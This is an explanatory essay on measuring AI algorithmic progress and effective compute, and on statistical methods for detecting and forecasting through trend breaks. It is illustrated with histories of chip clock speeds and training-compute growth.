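Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, removed later improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. All the changes together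 reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x at an easy loss target to 29x at a harder one. When they extend the curves to a typical 2023 budget of about 10^22 FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data (Chinchilla scaling) contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else they tested or took from the literature contributes 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1x a year. The first two changes, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of it on a log scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total may be only about 20-fold, or roughly 1.3x a year.

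In the 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about a fifth of all algorithmic gains, whereas its share in the newer reconstruction is 72%. Much of the gap arises because Ho and colleagues assume that the transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size, so the compute it saves hardly grows with scale. They also tried equations in which the scaling exponents change over time, and these fitted almost as well, so it is unclear from the historical data which equations are right. Genewein and colleagues attribute algorithmic progress largely to many incremental changes.

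The weakest point in the newer account is how far it extrapolates. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, but Gundlach and colleagues apply the results to budgets five orders of magnitude larger. When they varied the estimated difference between the two scaling exponents by 25% either way, the two large innovations still accounted for most of the gain. The finding therefore holds up to measurement errors of that size, but the test doesn't show that the difference stays the same at larger scales.

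If algorithmic progress comes in a few jumps, a smooth yearly rate is an average over them. A forecaster who extends that rate will overestimate progress in the years between jumps and underestimate it when the next one arrives. The rate also depends on the baseline. For a series of increasingly large modern transformers that all use the same methods, efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow at all when measured against a plain transformer.

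The 63% figure assumes that compute grows 4.1x a year. If the advantage over LSTMs rises as a power of compute, the exponent is ln 1.63 / ln 4.1, or about 0.35. With that exponent, measured algorithmic progress would slow to 37% a year if compute growth slowed to 2.5x a year, and would stop if compute stayed constant. A compute slowdown might also delay discoveries. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research that found that the largest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

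Better data would weaken this link. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, uses small-scale tests to compare two upgrades, one from GPT-2's design to that of the newer OLMo-2 and the other from 2019 web text to the heavily filtered datasets of 2025. Most of the gain came from the data, though the article warns against concluding that work on the models mattered little. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of only about 1.6x a year when data and model size are held fixed.

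The 3x and 6x estimates do not separate the effects of cleaner data from those of better algorithms, so extrapolating either estimate assumes that developers will keep finding ways to improve their data. According to Epoch AI's essay, capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data was the more likely reason. Such progress could continue even if compute growth slowed.

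### Post-training and inference

The 3x estimate leaves out post-training, for which Epoch AI's essay collects separate estimates. Individual post-training techniques usually improved performance by as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. The early reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, which developers trained to work through a problem before answering, had a gain equivalent to about 10x more training compute on GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH (competition mathematics). A single 10x gain would be a level shift, equal to about two years of pretraining progress at 3x a year. Further gains of that size at regular intervals would be a slope change.

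Outsiders can't yet tell which of these is happening, because developers disclose too little about their post-training compute for anyone else to fit a trend. The main published rate is an informal estimate of 3x a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Yet post-training may account for much of the recent progress. The SemiAnalysis newsletter *RL environments and RL for science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. If so, an estimate limited to pretraining would have shown no progress at OpenAI over that time.

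Reasoning models also shift costs from training to inference, the running of a finished model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with an eleventh of the training compute. But the newer model generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the benchmarks, which cost roughly $38, compared with $3.40 for the older one.

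The post counts the saving in training but leaves out the extra running cost, on the grounds that inference is cheap for anyone planning serious harm. That seems reasonable for misuse, but less convincing for ordinary commercial use, where, as Shah points out, running costs matter.

Inference is also becoming more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5x to 10x a year. For open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, it attributes about 3x a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with the similar figure for pretraining and concludes that the two agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the resemblance is misleading, because the figures measure different things and distillation explains most of the inference gain. In either case,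 forecasters should not multiply the two rates together. That would count the same improvement twice, since a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one is cheaper both to train and to run.

### Effective compute over three years

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows 10x a year. They multiply compute growth of roughly 4x a year by 3x for algorithmic progress, then round down. The table below instead uses compute growth of 4.5x a year.

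| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Rise over three years | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x (pretraining) | 13.5x | about 2,500-fold | 2.7 years |
| 6x (frontier models, many benchmarks) | 27x | about 20,000-fold | 2.1 years |
| 16x (catch-up) | 72x | about 370,000-fold | 1.6 years |

Training compute contributes the same 91-fold rise to every row. Varying the efficiency rate changes the three-year total by a factor of about 150, while assuming fivefold rather than fourfold compute growth changes it by a factor of two. The slowest and fastest cases reach a thousandfold rise only about a year apart.

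The last row is not a sensible forecast for the frontier, because part of the catch-up rate comes from copying stronger models, which leading developers cannot do. Without it, the other two rows still differ by a factor of eight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2x to 6x a year, and after three years the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 27.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that they are independent. Suppose compute growth falls to 2.5x a year. If efficiency keeps growing by 3x a year, effective compute rises about 420-fold in three years. But if part of the efficiency growth depends on compute, with the exponent of 0.35 from above, efficiency growth drops to about 2.4x and effective compute rises only about 230-fold. A forecaster who predicted the compute slowdown exactly but kept the efficiency rate at 3x would then overestimate effective compute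 by a factor of almost two, unless something else, such as AI-assisted research, sped up efficiency.

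## Testing for a break and forecasting after one

Forecasters can only correct for a change in compute growth or algorithmic progress if they notice it. Statisticians have developed tests for breaks, mostly for use on economic data, and methods for making forecasts when a break is likely but not certain. Tests that react quickly raise more false alarms, and forecasts that adapt quickly also respond more to noise.

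An invented series shows roughly how large that drawback is. A capability doubles every seven months for 20 quarters, then every four months for five quarters. On a log scale, its slope rises from 3/7 (0.43) to 3/4 (0.75) doublings a quarter, an increase of 0.32. The capability is measured once a quarter, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, so about 95% of measurements fall within a factor of two of the true value. This is roughly the error METR reports for time horizons.

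### A break at a known date

Sometimes a forecaster has a date in mind before looking at the data, such as the release of the first reasoning models. The Chow test then compares one line through the whole series with two separate lines, one before the date and one after. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so what matters is whether they fit better than chance would explain. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures on econometrics, gives the formula

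F = [(SSE₁ − SSE₂) / k] / [SSE₂ / (n − m)].

SSE₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and SSE₂ is the sum around the two lines. The number of coefficients that may change, k, is 2 here (the level and the slope). The two-line model has m = 4 coefficients in total, and n is the number of observations. Without a break, F is usually close to 1.

In the invented series, typical values are 8.5 for SSE₁ and 5.25 for SSE₂, so F is about 6.4. The threshold at the 5% significance level is 3.47, so the test would usually find the break. It would not identify the kind of break, because a level shift can also raise F above the threshold.

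The F test also assumes that the noise is equally large before and after the date. METR's error bars are wider for recent models, which violates that assumption. Hansen recommends the Wald test, a variant that can allow for unequal noise.

### Searching for the date

The date of a break is usually unknown, so a forecaster can run the Chow test at every possible date and keep the largest F, which is known as the sup-F test. With so many tests, the largest F will often exceed the ordinary threshold by chance, even without a break. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, calculated the higher thresholds needed. The table gives his 5% values for k × F in large samples.

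| | One coefficient may change | Two coefficients may change |
|---|---|---|
| Date fixed in advance at mid-sample | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Search over the middle 70% of the sample | 8.68 | 11.72 |

For one coefficient, the change has to reach a number of standard errors equal to the square root of the threshold. Searching for the break date raises that number from about two to about three. With two coefficients, the threshold for F is 11.72 / 2, or about 5.9, and the invented series has an F only just above it.

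The search leaves out the first and last 15% of the sample because a line through very few points is unreliable, but the most recent data matter most to a forecaster. The record for training compute is about 16 years long. In a series of that length with evenly spaced observations, the search cannot find any break from the last 2.4 years.

Even the higher thresholds can be too low. They assume a large sample and explanatory variables that behave the same way throughout, but a trend line's explanatory variable is time, which always rises. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) report in *Testing Parameter Stability* that the test performs poorly when explanatory variables are highly persistent or the size of the noise changes.

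Hansen shows how much this can matter with a forecasting equation for US GDP, fitted to quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The standard thresholds give a p-value of 0.008, which looks like strong evidence of a break. He then simulated many series without a break and ran the same search on each. Of these, 10.6% gave results as extreme as the real one, so the evidence was no longer significant. AI series are much shorter than 50 years of quarterly data, so simulated thresholds are probably the better choice there too.

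A series can also break more than once. Trying every combination of three break dates quickly becomes impractical, but Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, give an algorithm whose computing time grows only with the square of the number of observations, however many breaks there are. Forecasters mostly need the latest break, and Hansen's shortcut is to test the whole sample, split it if the test finds a break, and repeat with the later part.

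Estima, which publishes statistical software, warns that the algorithm cannot fit a kinked line, where the slope changes but the line does not jump. This matters for AI trends because a pure slope change has that shape. The forecaster can instead fit a kink at each possible date and compare the errors, which is easy enough for one break.

The date of a break may be very uncertain even when the break is obvious. Hansen finds strong evidence that US GDP became less volatile, and his best estimate of the date is 1983. One standard method gives a 90% interval of three calendar quarters for that date. Another, designed for small and moderate breaks, gives an interval from late 1980 to late 1993. Hansen is unsure whether the second method's intervals are too wide.

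### Watching a series as data arrive

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) test lets a forecaster check for a break as each new figure arrives. Every quarter, the forecaster predicts the next value, divides the error by its usual size and adds the result to a running total. While the model holds, positive and negative errors roughly cancel. After a break, the errors tend to have the same sign, and the total drifts until it crosses a boundary the forecaster set in advance.

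If the forecaster of the invented series keeps extending the old line and starts totaling the forecast errors at the break, the total averages 3.9 after three quarters, just over twice the standard deviation it would have by chance. But nobody knows when the break will come, so the total may start too early. If it already contains ten quarters of noise from before the break, it takes five quarters after the break to exceed twice its standard deviation.

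Frequent checking also makes false alarms more likely. With a boundary at 1.96 standard deviations, the chance of a false alarm is 5% for a single check but about 25% over 20 quarterly checks. A wider boundary lowers that chance but delays the detection of a real break.

Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, notes that Andrews's sup tests are generally better than CUSUM at detecting breaks in large samples. However, CUSUM can use the latest 15% of the data, which the sup tests must ignore.

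Andrews also devised a test for a break near the end of the sample. The forecaster measures how badly the model fits the latest stretch, say five quarters, and every earlier stretch of the same length. The p-value is the share of earlier stretches that fit at least as badly. Twenty earlier quarters contain only 16 such stretches, and they overlap, so even the worst fit on record would be fairly weak evidence of a break. The test can also signal a break when the data have become noisier but the trend has not changed, so Van Norden rescaled his productivity data to even out their volatility before applying it.

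### Straight line, kinked line or curve

Instead of testing for a break, a forecaster can fit several shapes and ask which describes the data best. More flexible shapes always fit more closely, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = n × ln(SSE / n) + p × ln n,

where p is the number of parameters, and the shape with the lowest value wins. In a kinked line, the date of the kink counts as a parameter. With 25 observations, each extra parameter has to reduce the squared errors by about 12% to pay for itself. Epoch AI has compared eight curves on capability data.

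The table shows typical results for the invented series, with BIC values relative to the best shape.

| Shape | Parameters | BIC above the best | Forecast two years on, relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 5.5 | 2 times as high |
| Smooth curve (quadratic) | 3 | 2.1 | 8 times as high |
| Kinked line | 4 | 0 | 18 times as high |

The kinked line correctly scores best, but its lead of 2.1 over the smooth curve is small enough that slightly different noise could reverse it. The two shapes are almost the same for most of the sample, so they are hard to tell apart using past data. Yet their forecasts differ by more than a factor of two after only two years.

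A forecaster can backtest the shapes to see how well each one forecasts. With an expanding window, the forecaster goes back to an early date, fits each shape to the data available at the time, makes a forecast and compares it with what happened. The forecaster then adds one observation and repeats this up to the present. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) found in episodes from economic history that models which fit past data well don't always forecast well.

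However, backtests are slow to reflect a recent break. Five quarters after a break, every two-year forecast that can be checked was made before it, without data from the new regime. The backtest may show that the old trend line has started to fail, but not which trend shape will give better forecasts from now on.

### How long a slope change stays hidden

A forecaster who wants to know whether the growth rate itself has changed has to estimate the new slope from the points since the break. With m equally spaced points and noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error of a fitted slope is

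√(12σ² / (m(m² − 1))).

| Quarters since the break | Standard error of the new slope | Change in slope, in standard errors | Growth in capability since the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 1.4 | 8-fold |
| 5 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 13-fold |
| 6 | 0.12 | 2.7 | 23-fold |
| 7 | 0.09 | 3.4 | 38-fold |

The change takes about five quarters to reach two standard errors, and by then the capability has grown 13-fold, compared with about 4.4-fold on the old trend. After five quarters the forecaster has only about an even chance of detecting the change, because noise is as likely to make the measured slope too low as too high. After seven quarters the chance is roughly nine in ten.

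These figures assume that the forecaster knows the date of the break, the old slope and the size of the noise. Not knowing the date matters most. If searching for the date raises the threshold to about three standard errors, as in Andrews's table, the typical delay is seven quarters rather than five. Estimating the old slope adds little to the delay, since the slope's standard error after 20 quarters is only 0.02.

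The delay is shorter if the forecaster also knows the old level and assumes that the series did not jump at the break. The forecaster can then use the growing gap from the old line as evidence, and that gap reaches two standard errors in three quarters. But a level shift would open a similar gap, and the forecaster has ruled one out only by assumption. Most of the extra wait without that assumption comes from having to distinguish a change in slope from a level shift.

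Persistent noise lengthens the delay. If every shock permanently moves the level, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, the standard error of the average growth rate after m quarters is 0.5/√m. The change then takes about ten quarters to reach two standard errors, during which the capability grows about 180-fold. Forecasters who treat persistent noise as independent tend to see breaks that aren't there, because their standard errors are too small.

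Economists have taken years to recognize some breaks. US productivity growth picked up around 1995, but van Norden quotes a study with data up to late 1998 that found it too early to say whether the long slowdown had ended. Estimates of long-run growth hardly moved until 1999 and then rose sharply in 2000.

Van Norden applied the end-of-sample test to Canadian productivity figures as they stood in each quarter from 1990 to 2009. His simulations suggest that the test would detect a lasting change of 0.7 percentage points in annual growth, half the average growth rate, within five years about half the time. Detecting a change twice as large would take about two years.

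Revisions to the data could also remove or create evidence of a break. Signs of a break in early 1999 disappeared when Canada's statistical agency revised its GDP figures in May 2002. In other cases, strong evidence of breaks appeared only in the revised data. AI data carry a similar risk. METR, for example, corrected its time horizons in March 2026.

### Why forecasts fail after a break

Castle and colleagues argue that structural breaks are the main reason economic forecasts fail, and that the most damaging breaks are location shifts, in which the average of a series changes. On a log scale, location shifts include both level shifts and slope changes.

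Other mistakes do less harm because their effects tend to cancel. Suppose a model of AI progress leaves out data quality. As long as data quality varies around a constant average, the forecasts are less precise but still correct on average, and the forecaster's past errors give a fair idea of future ones. After a location shift, every forecast misses in the same direction until the forecaster updates the average. This happens even if the model described the past perfectly.

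Models that pull a series back towards its long-run path are especially vulnerable when that path shifts, because they keep pulling towards the old one. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, discuss models of British wages, prices and unemployment that another economist had fitted to data up to 1979 and used to forecast the 1980s. The models that included long-run relationships failed badly. A simpler model that used only changes from one period to the next performed reasonably well, although it left out information that had been useful in the earlier data.

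A straight line fitted to the logarithm of training compute is vulnerable to breaks. After a level shift, refitting the line closes the gap between forecast and actual compute only slowly.

### Correcting for a suspected break

The simplest remedy is intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to every future forecast. If the trend is fitted in logs and a quantity stands at 64 when the trend gives 32, the correction doubles all later forecasts. The correction is appropriate if the level has shifted. If the 64 was noise, the new forecasts are twice as high as they should be, and if the trend has become steeper, they are still too low, by an amount that grows each year.

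Clements and Hendry show that when there has been no break, intercept correction leaves forecasts correct on average but makes them less certain. With a known trend line and independent noise, the correction doubles the variance of the error, because it adds the noise in the latest measurement to the forecast. Averaging the last four errors raises the variance by only a quarter, but the correction takes a year to adjust fully to a break.

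Differenced forecasts start from the latest value and add recent growth, without using a long-run trend line. Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, attributes the success of such methods to their smaller bias after a shift, despite some increase in variance. In the most adaptive version, the forecaster assumes that the latest period's growth will continue. This adapts to a slope change almost immediately, but it also carries any error in that period's growth through the whole forecast.

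The table compares two-year forecasts for a series of 25 quarters, using the growth rates and noise of the invented example. It gives the typical (root mean square) error in doublings, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of two.

| Method | Error if no break occurred | Error if growth sped up five quarters ago |
|---|---|---|
| Line through all 25 quarters | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| The same line with intercept correction | 0.7 | 2.4 |
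| Latest value plus the past year's growth rate | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Line through the last five quarters | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Line through the last seven quarters | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Kinked line with a known break date | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Castle and colleagues compare robust methods to insurance. Here, that protection makes the error much larger when there was no break, with the kinked line raising it from a factor of about 1.5 to about 2.2. But without the kinked line, a forecaster who misses a break is typically wrong by a factor of more than nine. The past quarter's growth rate is a poor basis for forecasting this far ahead, since its typical error would be about six doublings with or without a break.

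The kinked line looks best partly because it uses the right break date and includes no jump. A forecaster who has to estimate the date would do worse, and one who mistakes a level shift for a kink could do much worse.

### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that discarding all the data from before a break is often a mistake, even when a forecaster believes that the break has happened. Old data bias the forecast towards the old regime, but they also reduce the influence of noise. More old data are worth keeping if the break was small, if it happened recently, or if the noise has increased since.

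In the invented series, a line fitted to the five quarters since the break has a typical error of 1.7 doublings two years ahead. Adding the last two quarters before the break reduces the error to 1.2. Adding the last five brings it back up to about 1.6, and adding all 20 raises it to 3.2.

The best window depends on the date and size of the break, which the forecaster has to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore tried methods that don't require those estimates. In cross-validation, the forecaster tests windows of different lengths on the latest part of the sample and picks the most accurate. Pooling means averaging the forecasts from many windows. In *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, they also developed a reversed version of CUSUM for choosing a window.

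They compared the methods in 5,000 simulations of each type of break. After a large break, estimating its date and using only later data worked well. Small breaks were harder to date, and pooling windows without estimating a date worked better. The method that balanced bias against noise usually did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because it relied on poor estimates of the break. When no break had occurred, cross-validation and pooling without an estimated date increased squared errors by only two or three per cent.

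That is a much smaller loss of accuracy than guarding against a break caused in the invented series, but the conditions were also much easier. The simulated series had 100 to 200 observations, and the forecasts looked one step ahead. An AI forecaster with 25 quarters of data who looks two years ahead should expect a larger loss.

Hansen concludes, more practically, from the same simulations that the complicated procedures offer little gain. He recommends splitting the sample at the estimated break, although he concedes that there is "no good theory" of forecasting with breaks. His rule is reasonable with dozens of observations after the break. With only five, as in the invented series, discarding all the old data makes the forecast much less precise.

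### Weighting several growth regimes

Each of these methods produces a single forecast. A forecaster who is unsure whether growth has changed can instead consider several growth rates, give each a probability and update the probabilities as data arrive. Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies each rate's old probability by how likely the new data would be at that rate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

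Suppose a forecaster considers three doubling times for the invented capability and initially gives the old one a 60% probability. The fitted slope over the next five quarters is 0.75 doublings a quarter, with a standard error of 0.16.

| Doubling time | Growth over two years | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4-fold | 20% | under 1% |
| 7 months | 11-fold | 60% | 27% |
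| 4 months | 64-fold | 20% | 72% |

The measured slope is two standard errors above the old one, which would be significant in a conventional test if the date of the break were known. But the forecaster still gives the old growth rate more than a 25% chance, because it was the most likely at the outset. Someone who started with 5% on the fast regime and 95% on the old one would end with 29% on the fast regime. With so few data, the starting probabilities strongly affect the result, so forecasters should publish them.

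The weighted average of the three growth rates gives a rise of about 39-fold over two years. None of the regimes produces that figure, so a government that planned for it would be wrong in every case. Keeping the regimes separate is more useful, since a forecaster can then say, for instance, that the chance of growth above 30-fold is about 70%.

If there was no break, weighting adds little error on average but leaves the forecast less certain. If the five quarters had matched the old slope exactly, the weighted forecast would have been 10-fold instead of 11-fold. The forecaster would still have given the other two regimes a combined probability of 18% and had to plan for a wide range of outcomes.

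The probabilities can also change sharply. Van Norden describes a model of US productivity that switches between high and low growth. In September 2006, the model gave a probability well under 10% that the economy had been in the low-growth state in the first quarter of that year. By December 2008, the probability for the same quarter was well over 95%, and 15 months later it was below 60%. A government that had tied spending to those probabilities would have reversed its policy twice because of revised estimates for a single past quarter.

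### Breaks that have not happened yet

All these tests rely on signs that a break has left in the data. The figures up to this year may be exactly the same whether or not growth will change next year. More data make past breaks easier to find, but do not help a test date a future one.

Robust forecasts have the same limit. Clements and Hendry compared differenced models with models that return to a long-run path. The differenced models did better when the shift came before the forecast, but both had the same average error when it came afterwards. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no break occurs in the forecast period. If one could occur, they note, the forecaster would also have to consider which new growth rates might follow it.

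Advance warning therefore has to come from outside the series. The supply of chips, for example, limits the size of training runs whether or not their growth has begun to slow. A forecaster without such information can still allow for breaks by widening the forecast range. If a trend has a 10% chance of breaking in any year, the chance of at least one break is 27% within three years and 41% within five. Estimating that yearly rate well requires counting how often similar trends have broken.

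## Past breaks in compute and data: seen or missed

Planners can tolerate frequent breaks in a trend if someone usually predicts them. The chip industry is a good test case for this because it published its expectations every two years in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, and anyone can compare old editions with the chips that followed.

### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes each second. It used to double about every two years, with each new generation of chips. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, splits each doubling into a factor of about 1.4 from faster transistors and another of about 1.4 from designs that did less work in each clock cycle. The second factor had an obvious limit, because once cycles are short enough, the overhead of starting each one cancels the gain from shortening them further.

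The 2001 roadmap allowed for a slowdown. Its planners expected clock speeds to double about every three years until 2010 and every five years after that, reaching 5.2 GHz in 2005, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a book chapter from when the fastest chips ran slightly above 3 GHz, similarly forecast 10 GHz within five years.

Clock speeds nearly stopped rising. Intel released a 3.8 GHz chip in 2004 but cancelled the 4 GHz version, and its fastest desktop processors of 2016 ran at just over 4 GHz. The roadmap's forecasts were too high by a factor of 1.4 for 2005 and about seven for 2016.

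The cause was the power a chip uses for switching, which rises with its frequency and with the square of its voltage. Engineers had lowered the voltage by about 30% per generation, which halves the square. In his slides, Kahng already assumed a reduction of only 15%, which cuts the square by 28%, and listed a 25-fold improvement in power management that the industry would need by 2016. So the planners knew the mechanism, but the roadmap's figures were partly targets for suppliers. Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" as one of the project's tensions.

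In late 2006, Naffziger (2006) presented power limits as a central problem for processor designers. The 2007 roadmap cut expected growth in clock speed from about 17% a year to about 8%, citing limits on the power a chip could affordably use. This recognition came two or three years after clock speeds stalled, and even the 8% forecast was too high.

An older scenario, from the roadmap's 2000 update, did better in the long run. It assumed that clock speeds would rise only because transistors shrank. Its projection for 2005 was 1.7 GHz, less than half the true figure, so a reader that year would have had good reason to dismiss it. But its projection for 2014, 4.8 GHz, was only slightly too high.

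The industry took even longer to notice a later break. According to *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, a recalibration for the 2013 roadmap revealed that chip density had been falling short of the traditional doubling per generation since 2008.

### Deep learning and the growth of training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They found no jump at the transition, so the break was almost entirely a change in growth rate. Their results hardly change if the new era starts in 2012 instead.

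There is no forecast of this break to score, because nobody seems to have been tracking training compute at the time. The earliest study of the trend that Sevilla and colleagues list is OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published six years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous. The evidence was already public. The AlexNet paper reports that training took two graphics chips five to six days, from which OpenAI calculated a total of about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

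OpenAI repeated the exercise for 15 systems and found a 300,000-fold rise in training compute since 2012. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have predicted a sevenfold rise, which is too low by a factor of about 43,000. The bend in the trend becomes visible with data from before 2012, which OpenAI added only in a later addendum.

Specialists had noticed the underlying change much sooner. By 2012, leading speech-recognition groups agreed that deep learning would bring major advances. But they could know that the method worked without knowing how much more computing people would use for it. The old series also had only 19 systems in the 58 years before 2010, so a statistical test would have had little data.

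### The 3.4-month doubling

In OpenAI's fitted trend, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold growth a year. OpenAI was cautious about the distant future, but argued that the trend could continue for several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the short term.

The largest system on OpenAI's chart was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017. A 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet puts it at about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4 came out 65 months later, so continuing the trend to its release gives

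1.5 × 10^23 × 2^(65/3.4) ≈ 8.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the extrapolation is about 4,300 times too high. The result is sensitive to rounding. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) records that OpenAI first published the doubling time as 3.5 months, which would make the extrapolation about 2,900 times too high.

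Other estimates of the growth rate give very different answers from the same starting point.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Compute implied for March 2023 | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 8.5 × 10^28 FLOP | 4,300 times too high |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models, 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 20 times too high |
| Epoch AI, frontier models since 2018 | 5.8 months | 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 18 times too high |
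| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 times too low |
| Lyzhov, 2018–2020 | over 24 months | under 10^24 FLOP | at least 20 times too low |

Part of the error comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than other systems of its time. Extrapolating from it overshoots 18-fold even with Epoch AI's later estimate of frontier growth. The wrong growth rate accounts for the remaining factor of about 240.

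Luck explains much of the near miss in the fourth row, because AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4 both lay well above the line fitted to large-scale models. That line was at about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022. Extending it to March 2023 would have given a forecast of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute that GPT-4 used.

Some people saw that the trend couldn't last before the data showed it. In July 2018, two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) argued that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable. *On AI and Compute*, a forum essay, summarises his argument that the compute a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute in the largest experiments. Developers' spending therefore had to double every four to five months.

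OpenAI's post also considered cost. It estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars and that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, and concluded that absolute limits were far away. But if the compute trend had continued from a hardware cost of 5 million dollars, with performance per dollar improving 1.3-fold a year, the cost would have grown almost ninefold a year and passed a trillion dollars in under six years.

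In a post revised in February 2019, Garfinkel argued that the trend could mean extremely capable systems would arrive later than expected. Many people had taken it as a sign that they would arrive sooner.

Data seemed to confirm this in 2021, when Lyzhov noted that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. He concluded that growth had stalled. As a forecast, that would have failed badly, as the last row of the table shows. Two exceptional models three years apart are weak evidence of a growth rate, and GPT-4 came out less than two years later.

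### What had broken

Sevilla and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's result using 31 systems from the same period. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. OpenAI's calculation was sound, but with only a few years of data, the growth rate was more uncertain than the single figure suggested.

Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations for what happened next. One is that a single trend slowed after 2017. The other is that companies started a separate series of very large models in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, and OpenAI fitted one line through both groups. A line that starts among small models and ends among large ones is steeper than the trend in either group. Sevilla and colleagues prefer the second explanation, partly because a sharp rise in funding would explain the new group. However, they chose the models in that group by eye and set the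 statistical threshold afterwards, and they say they aren't confident in the distinction.

Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024 with about three times as much data. Among frontier models, a kinked line fit better than a straight one by 21 BIC points, even without the two outlying AlphaGo systems, and it fit better in every resampled dataset. The kink falls around the start of 2018, so the 3.4-month doubling trend had probably ended before OpenAI published it. But six years later, the interval for that date still ran from October 2016 to August 2019, and a straight line fit best for notable models as a whole.

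The cause is also uncertain. Epoch AI suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computing already available, so developers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP and needed dedicated clusters. The fast growth would then have been a period of catching up with available computing. This explanation fits OpenAI's account, in which most results used one to eight chips from 2012 to 2014 and large ones used 10 to 100 in the next two years.

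Sevilla and colleagues list the global chip shortage, the difficulty of training across many chips, limited budgets and undisclosed models as possible causes. The shortage began in 2020, too late to explain a break in 2018. Limited budgets look more plausible. Rough estimates put AlphaGo Zero's cost at 35 million dollars and GPT-3's at 4.6 million, which suggests that the spending on AlphaGo Zero was exceptional and that developers were not yet ready to go beyond it.

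### Model size and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. Under its rule, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

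People extrapolated the growth in model size. Sevilla and colleagues had earlier found that the parameter counts of language models were doubling every four to eight months. Even at the slower rate, parameter counts would have grown from GPT-3's to 13 trillion by July 2024, when Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion.

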